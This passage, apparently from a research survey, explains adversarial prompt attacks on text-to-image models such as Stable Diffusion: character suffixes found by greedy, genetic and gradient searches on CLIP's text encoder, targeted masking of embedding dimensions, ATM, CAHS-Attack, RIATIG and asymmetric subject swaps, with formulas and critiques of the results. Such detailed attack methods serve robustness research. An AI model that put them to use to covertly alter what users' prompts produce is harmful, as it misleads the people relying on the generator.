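$$\min_{x'} \cos(\tau(x), \tau(x')).$$

This formula doesn't include the generated image. Zhuang and colleagues assumed that moving a prompt's embedding far enough would also change the image. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with another attack, ATM, which passes each generated image to a classifier and tries to increase the classifier's error. ATM takes much more computation because it needs the whole generator during its search.

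Even five characters allow too many endings to test one by one. A US keyboard has 95 printable characters, including the space. CLIP's tokeniser converts capitals to lower case, which leaves 69 distinct characters and about 1.6 billion five-character endings. Zhuang and colleagues tried three ways of searching these endings without testing them all.

The greedy search tests every character in the first position, keeps the one that gives the lowest cosine similarity, and moves on to the next position. With 69 characters to choose from, filling five positions takes 345 tests. But the search never revisits earlier choices, so it can miss two characters that work only together.

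The genetic search works with a group of complete endings. In each round, it scores them all, keeps the ones with the lowest similarity, and makes new endings by mixing these and changing characters at random. Because it scores whole endings, it can find combinations that the greedy search misses.

Projected gradient descent uses CLIP's gradients, which is awkward with text because nobody can add a tenth of a letter. Zhuang and colleagues followed *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a method that Zhang and Liu had helped develop for attacking text classifiers. Each candidate for a place gets a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights for that place add up to 1, so the program can treat them as probabilities. It draws real candidates with these probabilities, computes the loss on the resulting text, and updates the weights $u$:

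$$u_t = \Pi\left(u_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t\right).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient averaged over several draws (Hou and colleagues found 20 sufficient), $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ replaces the result with the nearest valid set of weights. Suppose three candidates have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the gradient step changes them to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to 1.1, so the projection subtracts a third of the 0.1 excess from each, leaving about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. The first candidate is more likely to be picked in the next draw.

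Zhuang and colleagues tested the attack on 20 prompts and generated 10 images for each. The genetic search lowered the mean score by 0.074, about twelve times as much as random characters did. At a logit scale of 100, that drop divides the odds of the original caption against a fixed rival by about 1,600. The comparison with random characters is the most useful part of the result. It shows that a few mistyped characters at the end of a prompt are unlikely to change Stable Diffusion's picture, whereas a program that tests many endings on CLIP often finds one that does. However, twenty prompts is a small sample, and the score itself comes from CLIP.

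In one test, a successful ending depended on a hyphen. Adding "WALL-E", the name of the robot in a 2008 Pixar film, to a prompt about a bicycle lowered the score from 0.293 to 0.217, while plain "E" or "WALLE" had almost no effect. This is probably because the tokeniser separates letters from punctuation. It splits "WALL-E" into "wall", "-" and "e", presumably the same sequence that appeared in CLIP's training captions about the film, whereas "WALLE" produces different tokens. If so, the hyphen mattered because it completed a name that the generator responded to. Other successful endings look like gibberish, but some of them may also resemble something in the training captions.

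### Aiming at one object

The attack described so far can change the embedding in any way. To remove a chosen thing from the picture, the attacker first needs to know which of the embedding's numbers carry information about it. Zhuang and colleagues call these the steerable key dimensions and find them by comparing pairs of sentences.

Suppose the target is a dog. The attacker writes several sentences that mention one, such as "A boat on a lake and a dog", and a copy of each without the target phrase, such as "A boat on a lake". For pair $i$, with $s_i$ the sentence that has the phrase and $s_i'$ the one that doesn't, the difference vector is

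$$d_i = \tau(s_i) - \tau(s_i').$$

Each pair then votes on every dimension. If adding the dog raised the number in dimension $j$, the vote is +1, and if it lowered the number, the vote is −1. The program keeps the dimensions on which the pairs agree strongly enough. With $n$ pairs and a threshold of 0.9, the mask $m$ is

$$m_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{sign}(d_{i,j})\right| > 0.9\,n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

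For ten pairs, the sum has to exceed 9 in size:

| Votes in one dimension | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 up, 0 down | 10 | kept |
| 9 up, 1 down | 8 | dropped |
| 5 up, 5 down | 0 | dropped |
| 0 up, 10 down | −10 | kept |

One dissenting vote among the ten pairs lowers the sum from 10 to 8, because it replaces a +1 with a −1. A threshold that looks like 90% agreement therefore requires all ten pairs to agree. A threshold of 0.7 would allow one pair to disagree.

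If the signs were random, a dimension would be unanimous with probability $2/2^{10}$, or 1 in 512, so only one or two of every 768 dimensions would pass by chance. However, the test doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a tiny but consistent shift counts as much as a large one. The sentences with the dog are also longer and have an extra "and", so some of the unanimous dimensions may reflect the presence of one more item rather than the dog specifically. Pairs that swap the dog for another object of the same grammatical form would help to separate these two effects.

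The attacker then runs the same searches on the masked embeddings, minimising

$$\cos\left(m \odot \tau(x),\; m \odot \tau(x')\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors number by number, so the dropped dimensions become 0. Take an embedding of four numbers, (1, 1, 1, 1), and a mask that keeps the first two. One ending changes it to (−1, 1, 1, 1) and another to (1, 1, −1, 1). Both have a cosine of 0.5 with the original, so the untargeted attack has no preference. With the mask, the first ending scores 0 and the second scores 1, and the program chooses the first.

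In the targeted tests, the mean CLIP score fell 19%, from 0.229 to 0.186, compared with a 27% drop for the untargeted genetic search. Zhuang and colleagues report that the rest of the picture changed little. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't constrain the masked-out dimensions. The attack's precision therefore depends on how neatly CLIP separates one object from another, and on the ending being too short to disturb much else.

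### How the ending reaches the picture

CLIP's text encoder is causal, so adding characters to the end of a prompt doesn't change the vectors of the original words. When an ending removes a bicycle from the image, the change has to come from the vectors at later positions.

In a short prompt, most of those positions are padding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads by repeating the end marker, and *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026) points out that the vectors at these repeats are nearly identical to the summary at the real end marker. For the bicycle prompt, the denoiser receives each word's vector once and some version of the summary 69 times. If the noise takes up three tokens, the summary still fills 66 positions, and the noise affects every copy.

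Kim and No tested how much the copies matter by replacing selected vectors with zeros. They used 458 prompts that make the model reproduce a training picture almost exactly, and measured how closely each new picture resembled the one generated from the intact vectors. An identical picture scores 1, and they count anything above 0.5 as a near duplicate.

| Vectors set to zero | Similarity to the original picture |
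|---|---|
| The real end marker | 0.95 |
| All the words | 0.42 |
| All the padding | 0.07 |
| The real end marker and all the padding | 0.04 |

Removing the real end marker hardly mattered, because dozens of copies remained, but the picture was destroyed when the padding was removed, even though all the words were still there. Memorised prompts are unusual, though, and the denoiser might depend on the summary more for them than for other prompts.

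*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary prompts on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each of 3,000 pairs of prompts, such as "A blue bird" and "A brown chair", the study combined the word vectors of one prompt with the end-marker vectors of the other, including the padding. The images matched the prompt that supplied the end-marker vectors better than the one that supplied the words, with CLIP scores of 0.276 and 0.236. Two measures based on other models agreed. The object usually came from the prompt that supplied the end-marker vectors, while a colour from the other prompt sometimes survived. This shows that the denoiser tends to follow the end-marker vectors when they conflict with the words. Adding five characters to a prompt changes much less than this swap, because the end-marker vectors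 still summarise the original words too.

Yi and colleagues also examined how the endings act within cross-attention. When they swapped only the keys, which determine how much attention each position gets, the pictures matched the original words more closely, scoring 0.313 against 0.188 for the other prompt. When they swapped only the values, which carry the content, the two prompts scored almost the same, at 0.254 and 0.263. They attribute the keys' weak effect to the start marker, which takes more than 90% of the attention and leaves little for the other keys to redistribute. An altered ending therefore seems to work mainly by supplying different content, much less by drawing attention away from the words.

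The denoiser settles the overall shape of the image first and fills in texture later, so stray characters at the end of a prompt have most of their effect in the early steps, where they can lead it to lay out the wrong shape. When Yi and colleagues removed the text from the last 20 of 50 steps, the finished pictures were almost the same as before, with an image-to-image CLIP similarity of 0.996.

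Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) found the padding less important in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They masked some of the word vectors and then the same number of padding vectors. Masking the words changed the picture a great deal, while masking the padding had a negligible effect. They conclude that word vectors carry most of the content and that padding mainly carries style. This conflicts with Yi and colleagues' finding that the object follows the ending. But the conflict is weaker than it seems, because if the padding vectors are near-identical copies, removing seven of 68 leaves 61 that have the same effect. Testing what they contribute together would require removing most of them, as Kim and No did.

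Later versions of Stable Diffusion depend less on copies of the end marker. According to Kim and No, version 2.1 no longer uses it as padding. *Padding Tone* found that Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL ignore padding, but that the single end marker is almost enough to produce the image. On its own, it gave CLIP scores of 0.31 and 0.30, compared with 0.33 and 0.34 for the full prompt. Characters added to the end of a prompt can therefore still affect the image in these models, through the one vector that summarizes the prompt.

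None of this work measured the query-free attack, so applying its findings to that attack is an inference. The findings do fit the otherwise puzzling fact that a few characters at the end of a prompt can override a word whose own vector hasn't changed.

The picture may also change abruptly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, blended the embeddings of "a photo of a corgi dog" and "a photo of a bagel" in steps of 5%, and generated ten pictures at each step. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the pictures switched from corgi to bagel between 50% and 65% bagel. An ending could therefore move the embedding a long way without changing the object, and one more character could then change it. This is only a rough guide, since a real ending won't move the embedding along the straight line between two chosen prompts. If such jumps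 are common, a mean score like 0.203 may average over some pictures that hardly changed and others that show something else.

Zhao and colleagues use the attack to help customers of an image service check whether they are getting the model they pay for. They append a suffix and minimise the same cosine similarity until the picture changes, then adjust the prompt to bring it close to the point where this happens. Because that point differs between models, the prompt gives unstable results on one model, sometimes a corgi and sometimes a bagel, but stable results on others.

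### Changing characters inside the words

Attackers can also alter the words in the prompt. *CAHS-Attack* (Xia, Dai and colleagues, November 2025) changes three characters within the prompt and then appends three more. One of its examples turns "bicycle" into "bic)cle". A person can still read it, but the tokeniser splits the word into "bic", ")" and "cle". This removes the token for "bicycle", and with it the vector that an appended ending would otherwise have to outweigh. It also moves every later word at least two places along.

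The attack again minimizes the cosine similarity between the original and altered prompts, and again uses only the text encoder. Xia and colleagues describe their attack as black-box because it needs no gradients and no access to the denoiser, while Zhang and colleagues class the query-free attack as white-box. The two are more similar than these labels suggest, because both need a copy of CLIP's public text encoder.

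The first stage is a genetic search that always keeps exactly three characters altered. In each round, the program makes new candidates by either replacing an altered character with a different one or restoring it and altering a character elsewhere. Xia and colleagues left out the usual mixing of candidates because splicing two altered prompts together tends to make the text incoherent. The prompts with the lowest similarity go on to the second stage.

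That stage is a Monte Carlo tree search. Each prompt from the first stage is the root of a tree, and each branch adds one character to the end of the prompt, up to a total of three. To judge an unfinished ending, the program completes it several times with random characters and scores the results. It keeps a running average of the scores for each branch and continues from the branch with the lowest average.

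The branch with the best average may not contain the best ending. Suppose three trials on one branch give similarities of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.20, and three trials on another all give 0.30. The second branch has the lower average, 0.30 against 0.34, but the first contains the most damaging prompt. The program therefore also stores the lowest score from any random trial. At the end, it picks the best prompt from the genetic stage, the tree's main path and these stored trials.

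Xia and colleagues tested the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two sets of prompts based on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The short prompts are "A photo of" followed by the class name, and ChatGPT wrote the long ones. Each evaluation used 50,000 pictures. Text similarity is the cosine between the original and altered prompts.

| Attack | Text similarity, short | CLIP score, short | Text similarity, long | CLIP score, long |
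|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Tree search alone (three characters added) | 0.622 | 0.259 | 0.799 | 0.323 |
| Genetic search alone (three characters changed) | 0.234 | 0.163 | 0.388 | 0.256 |
| Genetic search, then "###" added | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.367 | 0.257 |
| Full attack | 0.185 | 0.149 | 0.328 | 0.253 |
| Tree search inside the prompt, genetic search at the end | 0.269 | 0.181 | 0.355 | 0.285 |

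The full attack lowers the CLIP score by 0.130 on short prompts and 0.065 on long ones. Changing three characters accounts for 0.116 and 0.062 of those drops, respectively. Judging by the CLIP score, the tree search adds little, and three hash signs do nearly as well as the ending it finds. Xia and colleagues nonetheless present the two stages as complementary.

The ending has a larger effect on FID (lower is better). On short prompts, FID rises from 18.5 without an attack to 65.6 with the genetic search and 118.9 with the full attack. But adding only "###" to the result of the genetic search raises it to 110.8. Almost any extra punctuation seems to make these already damaged prompts produce stranger pictures, without much reducing how well the pictures match the original prompt.

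The table also shows the limits of the assumption behind both attacks, that lowering text similarity moves the picture away from the original prompt. On long prompts, the tree search alone lowered text similarity to 0.799, yet the pictures matched the prompt slightly better than before. Reversing the two stages gave a lower text similarity than the genetic search alone, 0.355 against 0.388, but left the pictures closer to the original prompt. Text similarity is a reasonable guide to the picture when it falls very far, but smaller differences are of little use for predicting it.

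Changing characters inside a word can also spell a different word, which rewrites the prompt rather than corrupting it. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) found that an attack with two unrestricted character edits turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop", and that the generator correctly drew the new word. Xia and colleagues limit the number of changed characters but describe no rule against spelling a different word, so some of their successes could be rewritten prompts, although a bracket in the middle of "bicycle" clearly doesn't make a new word.

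### Why long prompts resist better

The full attack lowers the CLIP score by 47% on short prompts and by 20% on long ones. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the context and redundancy of longer text. In "A photo of" plus a class name, only the class name identifies the subject, and three well-placed character changes can corrupt it. A prompt such as "A mountain above a lake, with snow on its peak and pine trees on its slopes" contains several words that suggest a mountain. If the attacker corrupts "mountain", the words "peak", "slopes" and "snow" remain, and the attacker doesn't have enough changes to corrupt them all.

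The number of end markers probably matters as well. Yi and colleagues repeated the words of a prompt, as in "a yellow cat a yellow cat", to leave fewer places for end markers, and then swapped the endings as before. The more places the words filled, the more closely the picture followed them and the less it followed the foreign ending. With three tokens of noise, a seven-token prompt leaves 66 places for the altered summary, while a 60-token prompt leaves 13. This could explain why the tree search alone did not damage the pictures from long prompts.

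This mechanism can't be the whole explanation, because the repetition also made the text more redundant, and the two effects are hard to tell apart. A cleaner test would keep a long prompt fixed and vary only what fills the unused places. The mechanism also explains less about changed characters, which damage the word vectors directly.

Stable Diffusion uses at most 75 text tokens from a prompt. If a prompt already fills that limit, the generator cuts off anything an attacker appends, so the attack has no effect. This can't have happened to most of Xia and colleagues' long prompts, because a cut-off ending would have left the text similarity at 1, and the average was 0.799.

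Finally, the attacker in this comparison gets six characters whether the prompt is short or long, and six characters are a much smaller share of a long prompt. Xia and colleagues didn't test a budget that grows with the length of the text. With such a budget, the attacker could break "peak", "slopes" and "snow" as well as "mountain", and long prompts might lose much of their advantage.

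## How can ordinary words remove or replace the subject of an image?

When a user adds "and a feather" to "A photo of a silver salmon", Stable Diffusion can draw a feather with the outline of a salmon. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack called ATM (Auto-attack on Text-to-image Models) that finds such words automatically. ATM keeps the noun for the subject in the prompt, but it still made a classifier fail to recognise the subject for 91.1% of short prompts and 81.2% of long ones.

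In later attacks, the attacker also chooses what should appear instead, which is much harder. Some swaps work far better in one direction than the other. In one test, added words changed the subject from a fish to a turtle in 90% of attempts, but almost never from a turtle to a fish.

### How ATM finds its words

ATM uses gradients, which describe the effect of small changes, but text can't change by small amounts. The gradient version of the query-free attack faces the same difficulty. There is no word a hundredth of the way from "feather" to "magician", and neighbouring token numbers can belong to unrelated words.

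ATM gets around this by giving the encoder a blend of words. For each position $k$ that it may change, it keeps a score $\omega_{k,i}$ for every word $i$ in the vocabulary. It adds random noise $g_{k,i}$ to each score and turns the results into weights:

$$p_{k,i} = \frac{\exp\left((\omega_{k,i} + g_{k,i})/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\omega_{k,j} + g_{k,j})/\tau\right)}.$$

This function is the Gumbel-softmax, after the Gumbel distribution that supplies the noise. The encoder then receives the weighted average of all the rows in CLIP's token table. Each step from the scores to this average is smooth, so the program can compute how a small change in any score would affect the loss. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the blend is to a single word. Here is one draw with three candidates:

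| | "feather" | "magician" | "wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Weight at $\tau = 1$ | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Weight at $\tau = 0.1$ | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the encoder receives a mixture that corresponds to no real word. At 0.1, the mixture is mostly "magician", and closer to zero it is almost exactly one word. In this draw, the noise put "magician" ahead of "feather". Adding noise lets the program try words that don't yet have the highest score. Over many draws, "feather" would come first about half the time, "magician" 31% of the time and "wall" 19%.

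A mask protects the noun for the subject, so ATM can only replace other words or add new ones at the end. Unlike the query-free attack, it then generates a picture and passes it to a classifier built from CLIP, which scores the picture against 1,000 class names. With $h_i$ for the score of class $i$ and $y$ for the correct class, the margin loss is

$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; h_y - \max_{i \neq y} h_i + \kappa\right).$$

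If "silver salmon" scores 28 and the next best class scores 25, the difference is 3. Du and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 30, so the loss is 33, and it reaches zero only when another class leads by 30. In the paper's plots, CLIP's scores mostly fall between about 12 and 30. If the classifier uses the same scale, such a lead is practically out of reach, and the search keeps pushing after the classifier has already got the picture wrong. (One formula in the paper maximises this loss, but the algorithm lowers it, as the attack requires.)

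Two further terms keep the prompt readable and close to the original. For fluency, a language model predicts each word from the words before it, and ATM pays a penalty when its own weights differ from the prediction. For similarity, it uses BERTScore, which looks for a counterpart to each original word in the altered prompt:

$$S = \sum_i w_i \max_j \; v_i \cdot v'_j.$$

Here $v_i$ is the language model's vector for word $i$ of the original prompt, $v'_j$ is its vector for word $j$ of the altered prompt, and $w_i$ gives rare words more weight. This similarity term can restrain replacements but not words added at the end. Such additions leave all the original words in place, and because ATM's language model processes text from left to right, the vectors of the original words don't change either. With vectors of length 1, the score therefore stays at its maximum whatever ATM adds.

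The search runs for 100 steps, each with a new picture. ATM then draws 100 candidate prompts from the learned scores and keeps those whose pictures the classifier gets wrong.

Du and colleagues tested ATM on short and long prompts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a design that Xia and colleagues later used. They measured text similarity with CLIP.

| Prompts | Edits | Success | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
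| Short | Random | 79.2% | 0.69 |
| Short | ATM | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Long | Random | 41.4% | 0.94 |
| Long | ATM | 81.2% | 0.84 |

On short prompts, ATM's search adds only 12 percentage points to what random edits achieve. By contrast, random characters hardly affected the picture in the query-free attack. The results probably differ because a random word often names something the generator can draw. Such words also make it easier to fool a classifier, and a person who asks for a salmon and a feather has arguably asked for a different picture.

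ATM's search matters more on long prompts, where its success rate is nearly double that of random edits. Part of this advantage may come from changing more of the prompt, since text similarity was 0.84 for ATM and 0.94 for random edits. Without the fluency and similarity terms, ATM's success rate on long prompts rose to 91.3%, but text similarity fell to 0.37. The fluency term kept prompts more similar than the BERTScore similarity term did, with a text similarity of 0.79 when used alone, compared with 0.51 for BERTScore alone.

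### Why an extra word can displace the subject

Du and colleagues looked for patterns among ATM's successful attacks. The June 2023 preprint of *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* lists four. The conference version lists three and moves the fourth, on word position, to its supplement.

One pattern concerns how quickly a subject takes shape. A long prompt that defines a mountain ends with "steep slopes and a peak". When ATM replaces "peak" with "peafowl", the generator draws a peafowl and no mountain, even when the program encodes short prompts for the two subjects separately. To measure speed, Du and colleagues compared the unfinished picture at each step with the finished one, using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that is 1 for identical pictures. With steps counting down to 0, the speed at step $t$ is

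$$v(t) = \text{SSIM}(x_t, x_0) - \text{SSIM}(x_{t+1}, x_0).$$

Du and colleagues propose that the subject that forms faster fixes the outline of the picture, after which the slower one can't appear. This fits the finding by Yi and colleagues that the denoiser settles the overall shape first. Du and colleagues also generated 1,000 pictures of various classes from the same starting noise and found that the classes formed at very different speeds. But these differences don't show that the faster subject keeps the slower one out of the picture. Du and colleagues base that claim on the example of the mountain and the peafowl, and they give no count over many pairs. Their speed measure, SSIM, also covers the whole picture, so a plain background could make a subject look fast.

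The salmon and the feather illustrate another pattern, in which two subjects with similar outlines merge. Du and colleagues tested this by running the first eight steps with "a photo of a silver salmon" and the rest with "a photo of a feather". The result was a feather built on the salmon's outline, much like the picture from the combined prompt. When they switched to "a photo of a magician" instead, nothing like a magician appeared. They show the same effect in both directions for other pairs, including a rhino and an armadillo, and a sea lion and a spaniel.

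This is better evidence than the speed measurements because it comes from changing the suspected cause and observing the result. It also shows that two subjects can merge without being in the same prompt, since the denoiser received only one of them at each step. The resemblance can also be indirect. A howler monkey merges with a snake, and Du and colleagues attribute this to the trunk that comes with the monkey, presumably the trunk of the tree it sits in.

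In a third pattern, added words change which meaning of an ambiguous word appears in the image. "A photo of a bat" produces the animal, but "a photo of a bat and a ball" produces a baseball bat, and a heat map of the denoiser's attention links the word "bat" to it. Similarly, adding "and a traitor" to "a photo of a warthog" produces something like a military vehicle or aircraft. The nickname "Warthog" for the A-10, an American attack aircraft, may explain this result.

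CLIP's text encoder is causal, so adding "and ball" after "bat" does not change the vector at "bat". The denoiser must be able to draw either an animal or a stick from that same vector, depending on the vectors at later positions. Du and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of "bat", "baseball bat" and "bat and ball", and compared the pictures' CLIP embeddings. The embeddings for "bat and ball" were spread over almost the whole range of the other two groups, so the added words seem to make the meaning of "bat" less fixed without always reversing it.

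The last pattern, word position, is the weakest. A long prompt about clogs begins "A type of footwear" and mentions Dutch culture near the end. When Du and colleagues replaced "footwear" with the name of an unrelated object, the generator drew that object, but it still drew clogs when the same name replaced "Dutch". They suggest that a replacement before the subject's noun can have a different effect from one after it, but they also report subjects for which the reverse holds, so the pattern doesn't predict which position will work. The two replaced words also differ in more than position, because "footwear" names the kind of object and "Dutch" only describes where people wear it.

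### Choosing what appears instead

ATM counts any wrong subject as a success. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RIATIG*, instead try to reproduce a chosen picture from a prompt that differs from its caption. With $G$ for the generator, $y$ for the target picture and $c$ for its caption, the program looks for a prompt $x$ that solves

$$\max_x \cos\left(E_I(G(x)), E_I(y)\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \cos\left(E_T(x), E_T(c)\right) > \eta,$$

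where $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders and $\eta$ is the required difference.

RIATIG uses a genetic search that starts from an unrelated sentence and alters it with typing errors and substituted words. It scores each variant by generating a picture and comparing it with the target. When it has no access to the generator's gradients, it finds the words worth altering by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the score changes.

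Liu and colleagues attacked six generators, none of them Stable Diffusion, with ten examples each. To judge each picture, they had another model rank 100 captions, one of which described the target. The right caption came first for 9 of 10 pictures from DALL-E mini, an open imitation of DALL-E, and for all ten from each of DALL-E 2 and an unofficial version of Imagen. In a larger test on DALL-E mini, it came first in 45 of 50 cases. These rates are high, but the samples are small and the altered prompts often stay close to the target. For a clock flying in a blue sky, one prompt was "a colck is flying in the blue phoebe", from which most readers could still guess the intended picture.

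Zhang, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*, attack Stable Diffusion 2.1 under stricter rules. Their program may not use the target's name, non-English tokens, or any token from the ten words closest to the name in Word2vec, a table of word vectors learned from text. The attacker needs CLIP's two encoders but not the denoiser's weights.

The program first generates ten reference pictures of the target, such as a toucan, and encodes them with CLIP. It then alters the prompt to bring its embedding $f_x$ close to the embeddings $f_u$ of the $U$ reference pictures:

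$$L = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\left(1 - \cos(f_u, f_x)\right).$$

This attack compares a text with pictures, which is what OpenAI trained CLIP to do, whereas the query-free attack compares one text with another.

It also handles discrete words differently from ATM. For each word it may change, the program keeps a working vector that can move freely. At every step, it finds the real word nearest to the working vector, computes the gradient of the loss at that word, and uses the gradient to update the working vector. The encoder therefore receives only real words, but small steps can still add up to a change of word. Suppose two words lie at 0 and 1 on a line, the working vector starts at 0.10, and each step moves it up by 0.15. After two steps it is at 0.40, so the program still uses the word at 0. The third step takes it to 0.55, and the program switches to the word at 1.

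The test used 100 prompts and ten target objects, with ten pictures for each combination of prompt and target. In one version, the program replaced verbs, prepositions, adjectives and adverbs but kept the nouns. In the other, it added five words to the end of the prompt.

| Edit | Measure | ATM | RIATIG | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace words | At least one picture in ten | 2.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
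| Replace words | Average over all pictures | 0.5% | 1.3% | 25.7% |
| Add five words | At least one picture in ten | 4.8% | 2.9% | 35.1% |
| Add five words | Average over all pictures | 0.8% | 0.8% | 17.9% |

The paper doesn't clearly define the "one picture in ten" measure, but only this reading fits the numbers, because the rate rises as more pictures count. The average better indicates what a single attempt would produce. Even with the best attack, about three pictures in four didn't show the target.

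The test partly explains the large gap between the attacks. Du and colleagues designed ATM to remove subjects, which helps explain why it rarely produced a particular one. RIATIG did far better in its own tests, where the prompt could contain a misspelt form of the target's name. A CLIP model also judged the pictures, which may favour an attack that maximises CLIP similarity. Still, the new attack raised the success rate from 0.3% with unaltered prompts to 44.8%, far too large a change for the judge alone to explain.

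Zhang, Wang and Liu also varied which words the program could replace. On the one-in-ten measure, the success rate was 7.3% when it replaced only prepositions, 8.3% for adjectives and adverbs, and 14.7% for verbs. They conclude that verbs play a pivotal role in a prompt's meaning. But the new noun may matter more than the word it replaces. One successful prompt for a toucan was "A nematode is burrowing deep seabird the garden soil", in which "seabird" replaces a preposition. The results for added words fit this explanation, since adding words removes nothing from the prompt, yet success rose from 4.8% with one added word to 35.1% with five.

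Most of the words the program found are indirect names for the target. It used "pollo" (Spanish for chicken) to get a rooster, "deere" (from the manufacturer John Deere) to get a tractor, and "pepperoni" to get a pizza. Blocking the ten nearest words therefore leaves many other ways to refer to the target.

An attack is much more likely to succeed when CLIP's text encoder places the altered prompt in the target's category. Among prompts with added words, those placed in that category succeeded 66.9% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the whole group. For successful prompts with one added word, the researchers could already recognise the target in 83.6% of attention maps from the first denoising step. They inspected only successful prompts, so we don't know how often the target appears early but is missing from the final image.

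The same method can target a style, such as watercolour, while trying to keep the subject, but this worked less well. Replacing words produced the chosen style in at least one of ten pictures for 29.8% of combinations, compared with 17.5% for unaltered prompts. To preserve the subject, the program penalises changes to the embedding dimensions relevant to it. It finds these dimensions much as Zhuang and colleagues did, but from copies of the prompt that name other objects. Without the penalty, the success rate rose to 54.5%, but the share of pictures that still showed the original subject fell from 85.7% to 68.4%.

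### Why one direction can be easier than the other

Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, tested swaps in both directions. They wrote 100 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun, such as "a turtle swimming in an aquarium" and "a fish swimming in an aquarium". The attack adds five tokens to the source sentence $x_S$ to make the generator draw the target sentence $x_T$. It looks for the prompt $x$ with the highest score

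$$S(x) = \cos\left(H(x_T), H(x)\right) - \cos\left(H(x_S), H(x)\right),$$

where $H$ joins the vectors at all 77 positions into one long vector. The score rises as the prompt moves towards the target and away from the source.

At each step, the program uses gradients to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would improve the score at each of the five places. It keeps the best five tokens per place, randomly combines them into 512 new endings, and continues with the ending that has the highest actual score. It repeats this 100 times. An earlier method, developed for language models, changes one token per step. Shahgir and colleagues start by changing all five at once and gradually reduce the rate to 25%. They say this suits CLIP because it is not very sensitive to word order, but the success rate was only slightly higher, at 26.4% compared with 24.4% for the earlier method, over 1,000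 attacks each.

For each pair, they ran the search ten times and generated five pictures per ending. An ending succeeded if at least three of its pictures matched the target and not the source. To classify the pictures, they used InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. Its results matched the majority of three human raters in 86% of cases. CLIP's matched in only 70%, which is a reason for caution about attacks that use CLIP to measure success.

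The success rates on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were often lopsided:

| Scene | Swap | Success | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sky at sunset | plane to hot-air balloon | 80% | 0% |
| On a mountain | cabin to backpack | 90% | 20% |
| In an aquarium | turtle to fish | 0% | 90% |
| Swimming in a lake | swan to horse | 0% | 90% |
| Reading in a library | man to woman | 70% | 50% |

(In one figure, the paper gives 1.5% for the turtle instead of 0%.) Some pairs failed in both directions, such as a dragon and a knight beside a treasure chest.

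Shahgir and colleagues first expected attacks to succeed more often when the target sentence was more natural. They measured naturalness with a language model and found almost no correlation with success (0.05). The sentence about a fish scored as more natural than the one about a turtle, yet it was far easier to make Stable Diffusion replace a fish with a turtle than the reverse.

Two other measures worked better. One is how often the generator draws the target correctly without an attack, based on 64 pictures. It had a correlation of 0.28 with success, which makes sense because an attack is unlikely to produce a scene that the generator can't draw when prompted directly. The other is meant to reflect what the generator associates with a scene when the prompt doesn't name a subject. Shahgir and colleagues replaced the noun with a padding token and used the resulting embedding as a baseline.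 According to them, a target should be easier to reach if it is closer to the baseline than the source is.

The formula for this measure seems to have the wrong sign. As printed, it subtracts the source's cosine similarity to the baseline from the target's, so a positive value would mean the target is closer to the baseline. But the attacks succeeded more often when the value was negative (40% against 12%). These results contradict the paper's explanation if the values were computed with the printed formula, but fit it if the values are differences in distance, as the name "Baseline Distance Difference" suggests. The table below assumes they are differences in distance. "Easy to draw" means that the generator got the target right in at least 90% of unattacked pictures.

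| Target | Success, 100 handwritten pairs | Success, 1,000 automatic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to draw, closer to baseline | 60.0% | 34.9% |
| Easy to draw, farther from baseline | 17.1% | 21.3% |
| Hard to draw, closer to baseline | 17.4% | 12.9% |
| Hard to draw, farther from baseline | 4.7% | 8.7% |

The contrast between 60% and 5% comes from the handwritten pairs, but each group has only 19 to 31 pairs, and Shahgir and colleagues combined the two measures after seeing how each related to success on those same pairs. The automatic pairs, made from COCO captions, are a fairer test of the prediction. The best group of these did four times as well as the worst, compared with about thirteen times for the handwritten pairs. Some of the automatic pairs were poor, such as "herd of zebras" and "images of zebras", which may have weakened the result. The two measures help predict success on both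 sets but leave much of it unexplained, and about two attacks in three failed even in the most favourable group of automatic pairs.

The endings often contain the target's name. One that turned a cabin into a backpack includes the word "backpack". When Shahgir and colleagues blocked "castle" as a token, the search used "palace" or "fort", or spelled "castle" from smaller pieces. When they limited the search to single characters, like those in the query-free attack, it could remove a young man from a picture with a snake but couldn't move a bee from a flower to a leaf. They suspect that single characters can disturb CLIP's embedding but can't add new content to it. Even with whole words, every attempt to turn a red car blue failed.

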